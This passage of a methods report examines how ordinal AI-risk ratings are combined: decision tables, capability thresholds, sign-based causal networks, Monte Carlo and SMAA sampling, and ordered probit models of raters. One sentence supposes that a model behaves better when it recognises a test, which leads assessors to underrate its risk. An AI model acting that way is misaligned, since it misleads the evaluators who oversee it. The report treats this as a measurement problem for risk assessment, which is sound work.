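| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Track | Attend | Act |

CISA also draws the table as a tree. An analyst starts at the question about exploitation, follows the branch for each answer, and finds the action at the end. For a flaw with a medium effect and a public demonstration, the action is Track*. If attackers start using the flaw, the action becomes Attend, and if they also find a way to automate the attack, it becomes Act. Anyone who disagrees with the action can point to the step where they would have chosen differently.

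In all 36 rows, a worse answer never leads to a less urgent action. The table is therefore consistent with dominance, and its designers used their own judgement for the pairs that dominance leaves open. *Decision Points are Ordered Sets*, by CERT/CC, the institute's team for coordinating responses to software flaws, explains how order limits these choices. The action for any combination must lie between the actions for the combinations just below and just above it. If a team decides that S needs only monitoring and T needs an immediate response, it can choose either of those actions for P and Q, or any action in between. It can also give P and Q the same action without claiming that they are equally risky.

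In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021), Spring, Householder and colleagues defend this approach by saying that "Decisions are not numbers." They think numbers are more useful when there is data and people agree on how to measure, but argue that work on software flaws meets neither condition. They also point out that CVSS allows a half-point error, so if errors are normally distributed, a score of 8.9 has about a 40% chance of really being in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0.

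Organisations that accept different levels of risk can keep the same questions and change the actions. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends working on the table row by row, so that a colleague can say "I'm unsure about row 16".

Tables become unmanageable if they have too many questions or levels. An early SSVC tree had 225 rows leading to only four actions, so analysts were gathering evidence for distinctions that did not change the action. CERT/CC suggests reconsidering a tree once each action covers more than 15 combinations, which means 60 rows for four actions. A table for the three factors in P, Q and S would have 125 rows with five levels each, but only 27 with three. A table for the ten AIVSS features would have 59,049 rows with three levels each.

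CISA's version also doesn't let analysts answer "unknown". They choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, so the action looks the same whether they were sure or guessing. A clear table can still contain bad judgements. Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses that need testing before anyone treats them as fit for use.

### Thresholds as gates

Some questions in a tree are gates, meaning that one answer can settle the result regardless of the other answers. AI developers use gates in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. One such gate is a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would require stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability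 thresholds in nine of twelve published policies.

One of Anthropic's thresholds in that comparison was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had two levels. A model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

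The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-step decision. Developers first check whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue training or release the model.

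A model that crosses the threshold for biological weapons needs safeguards against that danger even if it is useless for cyberattacks, so nobody needs to add the ratings together. In a sum, the low cyber rating would partly offset the high biological one.

Suppose a developer requires a rating of 2 or lower for weakness of safeguards whenever attacker uplift is rated 4 or 5. P has an uplift rating of 5, and it passes because its weakness rating is 2. Q passes because its uplift rating is only 3, so the requirement doesn't apply. The developer can approve both without deciding which is worse, but would have to stop P if its weakness rating rose to 3.

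This rule would also approve (3,5,5), where the safeguards and the response are as weak as the scale allows. Near misses don't change a gate's result, however many there are. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem across the industry, which it calls "risk creep". Many models could each add a little risk without crossing any threshold, but together add a lot.

Gates also require judgement in borderline cases. Two assessors may disagree about whether a model's help is "significant" or its safeguards are sufficient, but they can at least work out from the wording what evidence to look for. For the weapons threshold, they could give some people with basic technical training access to the model and see how much further they get than similarly trained people without access.

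### Signs on a causal diagram

The rules so far compare whole sets of ratings. Another method uses the causal diagram to work out whether increasing one factor makes an outcome more or less likely. Michael Wellman introduced it in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). In a qualitative probabilistic network, each link has a sign instead of a number. A plus means raising the first factor makes high values of the second more likely, or at least no less likely, whatever values the second factor's other direct influences take. A minus means the reverse, a zero means no effect, and a question mark means the direction is unknown or varies.

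For factors with two values, such as strong and weak safeguards, the definition is short. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013), an older paper now online, Wellman gives a link from A to B a plus if

Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x)

for every possible state x of the other influences on B. An analyst can then find the effect of one factor on a distant one. Signs multiply along a path, as positive and negative numbers do, and they add where several paths lead to the same factor:

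| Signs | Along a path | Across paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| + or − with ? | ? | ? |

Adding a plus and a minus gives a question mark because the sign of the total depends on which is larger in size, which the signs don't show.

Here is an example with four factors: a model's capability, the strength of its safeguards, whether attackers get past them, and whether serious harm follows. It has four links:

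- Capability to harm is plus, because a successful attacker can do more damage with a more capable model.
- Capability to safeguards is plus, because developers protect their most capable models better.
- Safeguards to attackers getting through is minus.
- Attackers getting through to harm is plus.

The direct path from capability to harm has a plus sign. The path through the safeguards has the signs plus, minus and plus, which multiply to a minus. Combining the two paths gives a question mark, so the diagram doesn't show whether more capable models lead to more harm.

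Some invented numbers show that the same four signs can give either answer. Suppose developers put strong safeguards on 90% of highly capable models and 30% of the others, and attackers get past strong safeguards 10% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time. Attacks then succeed 14% of the time against highly capable models and 38% of the time against the others. If a successful attack causes serious harm 40% of the time with a highly capable model and 10% of the time with another, the overall chance of serious harm per attack is 5.6% for highly capable models and 3.8% for the rest. If the 40% were 20%, the chance for highly capable models would be 2.8%, and they would be the safer group.

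Other questions can still be answered definitively from the diagram. At any given level of capability, stronger safeguards reduce the chance of harm, since minus times plus is minus. If developers did not strengthen safeguards as capability grew, only the direct path would remain, so more capability would raise the chance of harm.

Analysts can settle some conflicts with a little more information. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013) divides links into strong and weak. In its example, antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they also disturb the gut bacteria, which can cause diarrhoea. A strong link changes a probability by at least 30 percentage points and a weak one by at most 30. Both links through typhoid are strong, so that path lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 points. Both links through the gut bacteria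 are weak, so that path raises it by at most 9 points. Overall, antibiotics therefore cannot make diarrhoea more likely.

The same labels wouldn't settle the AI example, because three strong links in a row guarantee a reduction of only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 points, while even a weak direct link could add as much as 30. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) gives an algorithm that locates the part of a network where such a conflict arises and identifies the information that would resolve it. In the AI example, that means comparing how much damage the extra capability allows with how much the extra safeguards prevent.

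Signs can also mislead an analyst who reasons backwards from effect to cause. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, shows that when a high value of one factor makes a high value of another more likely, the reverse holds for factors with two values but can fail for factors with three or more. Researchers had long assumed that it always held. In Carter's example, raising X always makes higher values of Y more likely, yet when Y rises from 2 to 3, the chance that X is at its lowest level rises from 17% to 27%. An analyst with five-level ratings can therefore use signs to reason from causes to effects, but shouldn't assume that a worse outcome makes a higher rating for its cause more likely. Carter suggests using a threshold to turn such factors into two-valued ones.

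Medical researchers have combined plus and minus signs with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that usually multiplies three ratings. *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024) marks a value that is too high with a plus and one that is too low with a minus. The procedure first removes some links so that changes don't spread from effects back to their causes.

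### Lost information and open choices

These rules discard anything assessors know beyond the order of the levels, which is a good reason not to use them when such information exists. If testers got past P's safeguards in 2% of attempts and Q's in 30%, a team that kept only the ratings of 2 and 3 would lose most of what the tests found. When assessors know only the order, the rules discard nothing, because the ratings never contained the distances that a sum relies on. Sometimes assessors know a little more than the order, for example that the steps grow towards the top of the scale. They can then check whether a ranking holds across many codings that fit what they know.

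The other complaint is that order alone often leaves the hardest choice open. Wellman gives an example in which it still rules out most of the options. A doctor is deciding what to do about an unnamed disease, and both the test and the treatment carry some risk. The doctor may or may not test, and may or may not treat after each result, which gives eight possible plans. Using plus and minus signs alone, Wellman shows that five of them can't be the best plan whatever the quantities are, including testing a patient and then treating them regardless of the result. That leaves doing nothing, treating without a test, or testing and treating only if the result is positive. Choosing among those three depends on quantities such as how common the disease is.

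Someone still has to choose between P and Q, and leaving that choice open may be worse than using a crude formula if people decide differently each time. This inconsistency is why Dawes's admissions committee did worse than a simple sum of the same information. A decision table can be as consistent as a formula. A team could agree on the rows for (5,2,2) and (3,3,3) before it knows which of its models they will describe, so that nobody can choose the order to suit a product about to launch.

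## How uncertainty passes through a chain of scores

A decision table gives the same action for P whether the assessors are sure that its attacker uplift is a 5 or are torn between a 4 and a 5. A sum or a product hides the doubt in the same way, unless someone carries it through the calculation. At least six kinds of doubt affect the comparison of P with Q:

- The level: the evidence may not settle whether P's uplift is a 4 or a 5.
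- Disagreement among raters: two assessors may accept the same evidence but have different standards for a 5.
- The coding: nobody knows how much worse a 5 is than a 4.
- The combination rule: adding the ratings gives a tie, and multiplying them puts Q ahead.
- Dependence: an assessor who overrates uplift may also overrate weakness of response, and the factors themselves may rise and fall together.
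- Missing causes: none of the three factors covers how many people would attempt the attack.

More testing would not settle the coding or the combination rule.

### The error-propagation formula

Scientists who calculate one quantity from several others have a standard way to carry uncertainty through the calculation. NIST's *Appendix A. Law of Propagation of Uncertainty*, from the US standards institute, sets it out for any number of inputs. For a result y that depends on two inputs, a and b, through a function f, it is:

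u²(y) = (∂f/∂a)² u²(a) + (∂f/∂b)² u²(b) + 2 (∂f/∂a)(∂f/∂b) u(a,b)

Here u(a) is the standard deviation of the error in a, or how far off the estimate typically is. The sensitivity ∂f/∂a is how much y changes per unit change in a. The last term contains the covariance u(a,b), which equals u(a) times u(b) times the correlation between the two errors. With more inputs, there is one squared term for each input and one covariance term for each pair.

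Suppose two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.14 if the errors are independent and 0.20 if they always move together. Shared errors partly cancel in the difference between the scores, because the covariance is subtracted. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.14 if the errors are independent. When one harsh assessor rates both P and Q, the gap between the two scores may be more reliable than either score.

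Every term in the formula assumes a cardinal scale, because a standard deviation is a distance, a sensitivity needs a unit, and a covariance multiplies two distances. If assessors think P's uplift is equally likely to be a 4 or a 5, coding the five levels as 1 to 5 gives a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, or 11% of the mean. Coding them as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 gives the same judgment a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, or 67% of the mean.

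Measurement specialists make the same distinction. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (third edition) defines an *ordinal quantity* as one that has an order but no algebraic operations, such as abdominal pain rated from zero to five.

The formula is also approximate, because it treats f as a straight line near the estimate. This works well when f is smooth and the input errors are small. But a rating changes by a whole level at a time, and a lookup table jumps from one action to the next, so the table has no slope to use as a sensitivity.

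### Why composite scores look too precise

The formula can still show what a framework's own arithmetic implies. Take the average of n scores, each with standard deviation σ, where every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of ten scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a standard deviation of 0.032 if the errors are independent and 0.074 if their correlation is 0.5. With 100 scores, the independent figure falls to 0.010, but the correlated one falls only to 0.071. A developer who assumes independence can therefore make the average look as precise as they like by adding more questions.

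Multiplying scores increases their relative uncertainty. If ten numbers are each uncertain by about 10%, their product is uncertain by roughly 32% if the errors are independent and 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding factors therefore makes an average look more certain and a product less certain, even if nobody has learned anything new about the AI system.

Ratings of an AI system are likely to share errors, because the same people often produce them from the same evidence. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, assessors might underrate its autonomy, tool use and unpredictability all at once.

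*New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) describes how planners compared ten sets of elevators for an unbuilt office building. They simulated 21 days with traffic between 80% and 120% of the forecast. Heavy traffic lengthened waits and journeys together, and the errors in the four performance measures had correlations between 0.8 and 1. Tervonen modelled the errors jointly because treating them as independent would have biased the results. The four measures also reflected much the same thing, so the planners set minimum weights for cost and floor space to stop performance from dominating the decision. A risk framework with several questions about an agent's freedom to act could give that freedom too much weight in the same way.

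### What the CORTEX simulation varied

Some AI frameworks report a spread along with the score. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. They rated each group's likelihood and impact on scales that go up to 5, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

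where U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact)

The other five letters stand for modifiers between 0 and 1 for context sensitivity, the level of oversight the system requires, its technical exposure, its deployment environment, and the risk left after safeguards. Scores from 0.50 to 0.69 are Moderate and those from 0.70 to 0.84 are High.

Muhammad and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which computes the score for many randomly drawn sets of inputs. They drew 1,000 sets for each of ten groups. Likelihood and impact varied by up to 10% either way, and the modifiers had standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05. The scores had standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015. Prompt injection, for example, scored 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts it safely inside the High band.

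This precision comes from the narrow ranges of the inputs. A likelihood of 4 varies only between 3.6 and 4.4, so no draw includes a 3 or a 5. Yet a difference of one level can change the result by about three times the typical standard deviation. False outputs, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, score 0.705 and are rated High, while insecure interfaces, with a likelihood of 3 and the same impact, score 0.669 and are rated Moderate.

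The simulation also kept the six weights, the formula and the constant 3 in the exponent fixed. Muhammad and colleagues say organisations can tune this constant to their appetite for risk, and give 4 to 5 as examples of higher values. With a constant of 5, insecure interfaces would score 0.730 and become High. The paper doesn't mention correlation between the inputs. The modifiers' errors give the score a standard deviation of 0.010 if they are independent, and 0.017 if the correlation between each pair is 0.5.

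Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formally carry uncertainty about the subjective modifier values through the whole calculation. Two of the published standard deviations also need checking. Failures to escalate to a human and lack of monitoring have identical inputs, so the two should nearly match, but the paper gives 0.0150 and 0.0113. The larger figure may be a misprint, because the upper ends of the two distributions are almost the same.

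The paper's explanation of what drives the scores doesn't fit the formula either. It describes some vulnerabilities as much more sensitive to the modifiers than others, but in a weighted sum a given change in a modifier has the same effect on every vulnerability. It also reports that lowering the remaining risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one score by 0.02 to 0.03, whereas the formula would lower it by 0.0075.

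### Certain about opposite answers

A simulation that varies only the ratings can mislead badly, as P and Q show. Suppose P's uplift rating is equally likely to be 4 or 5, everyone is sure of the other five ratings, and the framework multiplies ratings.

| Codes for levels 1 to 5 | P's product | Q's product | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 or 20 | 27 | Q leads in every draw |
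| 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 | 40 or 200 | 27 | P leads in every draw |

An analyst who used codes of 1 to 5 would report with 100% confidence that Q is worse, and one who used the other codes would be just as confident that P is worse. Running a million draws would not help either analyst, because the choice of codes reverses the ranking and the simulation never varies that choice. If an analyst gave the two codings an equal chance, P would rank as worse in half the draws, and all of the uncertainty about the order would come from the codes.

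### Carrying a range of levels through a table

One remedy uses no codes at all. It works for any table in which a worse rating never leads to a less urgent action:

1. For each factor, record the lowest and highest levels that the assessors consider possible.
2. Look up the action for the lowest level of every factor.
3. Look up the action for the highest level of every factor.
4. Report both actions. The right one must be one of these or lie between them.

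Two lookups are enough to find the range, however many combinations lie in between. If the result feeds into another table, the analyst carries both ends of the range forward. When a higher rating on a factor reduces risk, the analyst swaps the two ends of that factor's range.

CISA's table for software flaws, for example, has no "unknown" option. An analyst might know that a flaw gives attackers total control and that they can't automate the attack, but not whether anyone has publicly demonstrated an attack, or whether the effect on people and essential services would be medium or high. The action is Track if there has been no demonstration and the effect is medium, but Attend, which is two steps more urgent, if there has been a demonstration and the effect is high. The organisation can see that its answer depends on a guess, and settling either question would narrow the range to two neighbouring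 actions. If the effect were low, every answer about exploitation would lead to Track, so the analyst could stop investigating.

Ranges can also be used to compare risks. Even if P's uplift is 4, its scores of (4,2,2) dominate S's (2,2,1), so P is worse than S whichever rating is right. P and Q remain unranked with either rating.

The method assumes nothing about how uncertain ratings depend on each other, which makes it safe but can make it too cautious. Suppose one doubtful test result could raise the safeguards rating of both P and S from 2 to 3. Comparing P at its lowest with S at its highest would pair a 2 with a 3 and no longer show that P dominates S. But the test result changes both ratings together, so P dominates S whether they are both 2 or both 3. The analyst can show this by comparing the scenarios once for each possible test result. Comparing them separately for each possible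 value also helps when a factor, such as a model's capability, affects the outcome in two opposite ways.

When many factors are uncertain, the range may run from the least urgent action to the most urgent. It also doesn't show which end is more likely.

### Sampling the codes as well as the ratings

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) gives more detail by calculating how often each option comes first as the uncertain parts of a model vary. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced it in *SMAA* for groups who could not state how much weight each factor should have. Lahdelma, Miettinen and Salminen (2003) extended it in *Ordinal criteria in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA)* to factors on which experts can only rank the options. This version, SMAA-O, draws random numbers for the levels and sorts them, so each draw gives the levels different values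 but keeps their order.

Finnish officials used stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis to choose a site for a waste treatment plant near Lappeenranta. They had only ordinal data and no information about anyone's priorities (Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen, 2002, *Locating a waste treatment facility by using stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*). They made the final choice using the results together with other considerations. The method can also mix ordinal data with measurements, as *multicriteria decision analysis for choosing the remediation method* describes for a landfill clean-up. A developer could likewise combine a measured attack success rate with a rating for weakness of response.

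Adapted to risk ratings, the procedure is:

1. Draw a rating for every factor that is in doubt. If several people rated the scenarios, pick one person at random and use all of their ratings, which keeps a harsh rater's errors together.
2. Draw a random number for each level and sort the numbers into ascending order. These are the codes for this draw.
3. If the rule uses weights and nobody knows them, draw those too.
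4. Compute a result for each scenario and rank the scenarios.
5. Repeat many times and report the share of draws in which each scenario ranked first.

Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws are enough to get each share within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many factors there are. With 1,000 draws, the margin is about three points. These margins cover only the noise from random drawing, not any error in the model.

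The percentages below, which can be worked out exactly, show how often P ranks above Q. Each row makes a different assumption about the codes or the rule. In every row, the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factors have equal weights.

| Codes and rule | P's uplift is 4 | P's uplift is 5 | Equal chance of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same codes for all factors, added | 33% | 56% | 44% |
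| Separate codes for each factor, added | 24% | 51% | 37% |
| Same codes for all factors, multiplied | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| Same codes with steps that grow towards the top, added | 40% | 100% | 70% |

S doesn't rank first in any row, because P and Q both dominate it. The order of P and Q is uncertain, although the earlier simulation made it look certain. A little more knowledge can settle that order. As the last row shows, P ranks first in every draw if the assessors agree that each step is larger than the one below it and further testing confirms that P's uplift is a 5.

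The condition under which P leads may be more useful than these percentages, because assessors can discuss it directly. Q is one level higher than P on two factors. If the factors share codes and the framework adds them, P leads whenever the rise from level 3 to P's uplift rating is more than twice the step from 2 to 3. Similarly, SMAA reports the typical weights that would make each option the best. Tervonen describes this as an inverse approach, in which people learn which preferences lead to which choice without having to state their own first.

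### How the sampling method affects the answer

The 44% in the first row is the share of randomly drawn codings and ratings that put P ahead of Q, so it depends on how the analyst draws them. It is not the probability that P is more dangerous than Q. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts generally give every model compatible with their information the same probability. There is more than one way to do this. If the framework multiplies the codes, drawing them evenly between 0 and 1 puts P ahead in 33% of draws, while drawing their logarithms evenly puts P ahead in 44%. Both methods preserve the order of the levels, and neither uses any information about the steps between them.

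Dias and Vetschera found a much larger effect in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*. They ranked the university systems of 20 countries on four equally weighted attributes. They knew each country's score on each attribute, but not how much a given score was worth. A common method draws random values, sorts them and assigns them to the scores in order. It put the United Kingdom first in 76% of 10,000 draws and Germany first in 24%. Another method reversed these percentages.

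The reversal came from two attributes on which many countries had low scores. Sorted random values rise by the same amount, on average, from one score to the next, so when scores are crowded at the bottom, value climbs steeply there and flattens near the top. This nearly erased Germany's lead over the United Kingdom on both attributes. The alternative method builds each curve by repeatedly splitting the range of scores, and makes upward and downward bends equally likely. With this method, 12 of the 20 countries also reached ranks that they never reached with the common method. Dias and Vetschera consider this wider spread an advantage because it alerts decision-makers to results that are possible.

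Their correction uses the known distances between scores, which an ordinal rating doesn't have. But sorting random numbers builds in an assumption for ratings too, because it makes the steps between levels equal on average. In the codes 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, the top step covers 40 of the 49 points between the lowest and highest levels. Only about 0.6% of draws give the top step a share that large.

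Scales for real harms can be far more uneven. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, the step from the fourth severity level to the fifth accounts for about 99% of the difference in deaths between the first and fifth levels. Sampling codes this way would produce a top step with such a large share about once in 670,000 draws, so an analyst who used it for a scale of catastrophic harm would almost never try codes that resembled the numbers of deaths.

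It is therefore worth running the analysis with several sampling methods, including one that draws the logarithms of the codes over a wide range. A result that holds under all of them, such as S never ranking first, doesn't depend on the method. If P's share runs from 33% to 70%, the analyst should report that range and the assumptions behind each end. Sampling can't make up for a cause the model leaves out, such as the number of people who would attempt each attack.

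### Impact scores on causal links

In a causal model, the numbers may belong to the links instead of the factors. The Longterm Wiki, a website about AI risk, has a model of this kind called the *AI Transition Model*, in which root factors influence scenarios and the scenarios influence long-term outcomes. The pages are machine-assisted drafts and their numbers are not evidence about AI risk, but they illustrate the format well. *Root Factors* gives each of seven factors an impact score from 0 to 100 for each of three scenarios. An arrow shows whether the factor makes the scenario more likely, less likely, or could do either. These are the scores for three of the factors:

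| Scenario | Capabilities of AI | Potential for misalignment | Competence of civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | 80 ↑ | 85 ↑ | 55 ↓ |
| Catastrophe caused by humans | 65 ↑ | 30 ↑ | 60 ↓ |
| Lock-in over the long term | 70 ↑ | 60 ↑ | 75 ↔ |

The arrows work like the signs in a qualitative network, with ↔ corresponding to "?". The scores are harder to use because the page doesn't define what an 85 measures. It could be a change in probability, a share of the total influence, or a strong impression. The seven scores for AI takeover add up to 380, so they can't be percentages of one total.

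Using 101 levels instead of five doesn't give a scale a unit, though it makes the scores look more like measurements. Someone might rank the seven factors by ignoring the arrows and adding each factor's three scores, which puts misalignment potential fourth. Cubing each score before adding keeps the individual scores in the same order but moves misalignment potential up to second.

Even if the scores were quantities, a small gap between two of them would be weak evidence of a real difference. Suppose the scores of 85 and 80 for AI takeover each had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that the two were in the wrong order would be about 36% if the errors were independent, and about 21% if their correlation was 0.8. The page gives no uncertainties or correlations, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 5 matters.

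The same website tries to account for risks that make each other worse. *Risk Interaction Matrix Model* combines two risks with severities S₁ and S₂ as:

Combined severity = S₁ + S₂ + I × √(S₁ × S₂)

The coefficient I runs from −1, where the risks partly offset each other, to +2, where they strongly reinforce each other. For a larger group of risks, the model adds up the severities and adds one interaction term for each pair. In its example, the severities of four risks (0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6) add up to 2.6, and the interaction terms add 2.77, for a total of 5.37.

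The formula has the same form as the variance of a sum, but severities are not variances, and the page gives no other reason for using a square root. If S₁ and S₂ were variances, √(S₁ × S₂) would be the product of the two standard deviations, and I would be twice the correlation. Some of the page's coefficients go up to 2.4, above its own maximum, which would then mean a correlation of 1.2, though correlations cannot exceed 1.

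More than half of the 5.37 comes from the interaction terms, so the total depends heavily on coefficients that are very hard to estimate. If each of the six coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.3, the total's standard deviation would be about 0.5 if the errors were independent and about 1.2 if they all moved together. The larger figure may be more realistic, since someone who overestimates one interaction probably overestimates the others. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the severities. The number of coefficients also grows quickly, from 6 for four risks to 190 for twenty.

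The formula can also count the same harm twice. Suppose an assessor rates the severity of a race between AI developers at 0.7, partly because racing would lead them to neglect alignment. The interaction term between racing and misalignment then adds that effect again. Varying the coefficients in a simulation would not reveal the mistake, because every draw would contain it. Assessors can avoid it only by agreeing before they rate anything on whether a risk's severity includes the other risks it causes.

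## Treating ratings as signs of a hidden quantity

Analysts can draw codes at random when they know nothing about the distances between levels. With a large set of ratings, they can learn something about those distances if they assume that each rating reflects an underlying quantity that varies smoothly. An assessor who gives a model's safeguards a 3 is then reporting that their weakness lies between two boundaries in the assessor's mind. Ann and Ben, for example, set the boundary for "weak" safeguards at success rates of 40% and 15% respectively. Testers could measure the underlying quantity in that case. Usually nobody can observe it, so analysts have to estimate the quantity and the boundaries together.

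### The ordered probit model

The ordered probit model treats an assessor's impression of a case as the case's hidden value, η, plus a random error. The error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a five-level scale, four cut points divide the line into five intervals, and the assessor reports the level whose interval contains their impression. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which applies the model to ratings of chatbots, gives the probability of level k as:

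P(level k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

Here τₖ is the cut point at the top of level k, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The lowest interval has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit.

Suppose the safeguards in Q have a hidden value of 0 and Ann's cut points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The chance that she gives a 3 is Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.5), or 38%. Ben is harsher, so each of his cut points is one unit lower.

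| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Ben | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% |

Ben's 4 covers the same interval as Ann's 3, so the two ratings are the same evidence about the safeguards. An analyst who knew the cut points could correct for the difference. In practice, the analyst looks for the hidden values and cut points that best explain the ratings.

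The model also makes good use of small samples. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* points out that a single rating of 5 makes a 4 more likely next time, as well as another 5. Treating the levels as unrelated categories would miss this.

### Separating the raters from the cases

An analyst can give every rater a separate set of cut points, but that means estimating four numbers per rater. A simpler option keeps the spacing the same for everyone and moves all of a rater's cut points up or down together, as with Ben. The many-facet Rasch model takes this approach. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as:

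log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares the chance of choosing level k with the chance of choosing the level below. On the right, θ is the hidden value of the case, δ is how hard it is for any case to score highly on this question, α is how strictly this rater scores, and τₖ is the threshold for level k.

Estimating α requires raters to overlap. If Ann rated only P and Ben rated only Q, no calculation could separate Ben's harshness from a real difference between the safeguards. They need to rate some of the same cases, or share cases with other raters who link them. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech, including 70 reference comments with more than 200 sets of ratings each. The MIT survey of AI risks also has some overlap, because its experts rated more than three risks each on average.

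One panel's ratings of P, Q and S are far too few for this method, because an analyst would have to estimate four cut points and three hidden values from only three ratings per factor. The method also requires raters to have used every level. The panel rated weakness of response 2, 3 and 1, so an analyst could not estimate from those ratings where a 4 ends and a 5 begins.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed a similar method for checking AI graders against human ones. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher and an AI grader who score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. Their ordered logistic model replaces the normal distribution with another bell-shaped curve. The estimated gaps between cut points range from 0.62 to 1.82 units, so an extra point represents about three times as large a difference in some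 parts of the scale as in others.

These data are simulated, so they show how the method works and not how real graders behave. The results also depend on the analyst's starting assumption that each gap is about 0.9 units. With only a few ratings, this assumption would keep the estimates close to equal spacing even if the true gaps were unequal.

The method can also help explain why raters disagree. In another simulated example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement between graders was worse than chance. Most of the disagreement came from the human graders consistently giving higher scores than the AI graders, and agreement improved substantially once the researchers removed that difference. A risk panel could use the same calculation to check whether its members disagree about the cases or only about how bad a case must be to deserve a 4. The calculation cannot show whose standard is right,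 which is what the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses really disagreed about.

In Sachdeva and Boudol's analysis of real ratings, nine language models put comments in nearly the same order as people did (correlation 0.92). But the models set a much higher bar for the most severe questions, about dehumanising language, violence and genocide. Their thresholds on those questions were out of order, which means that at least one answer option was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. The usual check, which measures agreement between raters, did not reveal this because the models agreed fairly well with each other about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76).

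People had trouble with the same questions. Their ratings fitted the measurement scale better after researchers merged the five levels for violence and genocide into two. A five-level scale for catastrophic AI harm might also contain levels that raters don't distinguish.

### When average ratings mislead

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the levels as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can make a difference appear where none exists, hide a real difference, or reverse its direction.

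An invented example shows all three errors. Many experts rate two AI risks from 1 to 5, and all of them have cut points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their hidden views of risk B have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their views of risk A vary more, with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the results for three possible hidden means of A.

| Hidden mean of A | Hidden mean of B | Average rating of A | Average rating of B | Error |
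|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.02 | 4.57 | False alarm |
| 5.85 | 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.57 | Missed difference |
| 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.23 | 4.57 | Reversed difference |

The errors arise because the scale stops at 5. An expert who would place A at 7 can only write 5, but one who would place it at 2 can write 2, so wide disagreement pulls the average down. Severe AI risks are likely to meet these conditions, because their ratings are near the top of the scale and experts disagree about them. Adding more raters would not help. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards that average ordinal scores of AI models. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal questions does not solve the problem, though many risk frameworks do this.

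With enough raters, averages put risks in the right order if the raters share the same cut points and their views are equally spread out for every risk. A higher hidden mean then makes high ratings more likely throughout the scale. To detect unequal spreads, an analyst needs a model with a separate standard deviation for each risk, which takes more data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting ordinal models in R, a free statistics program.

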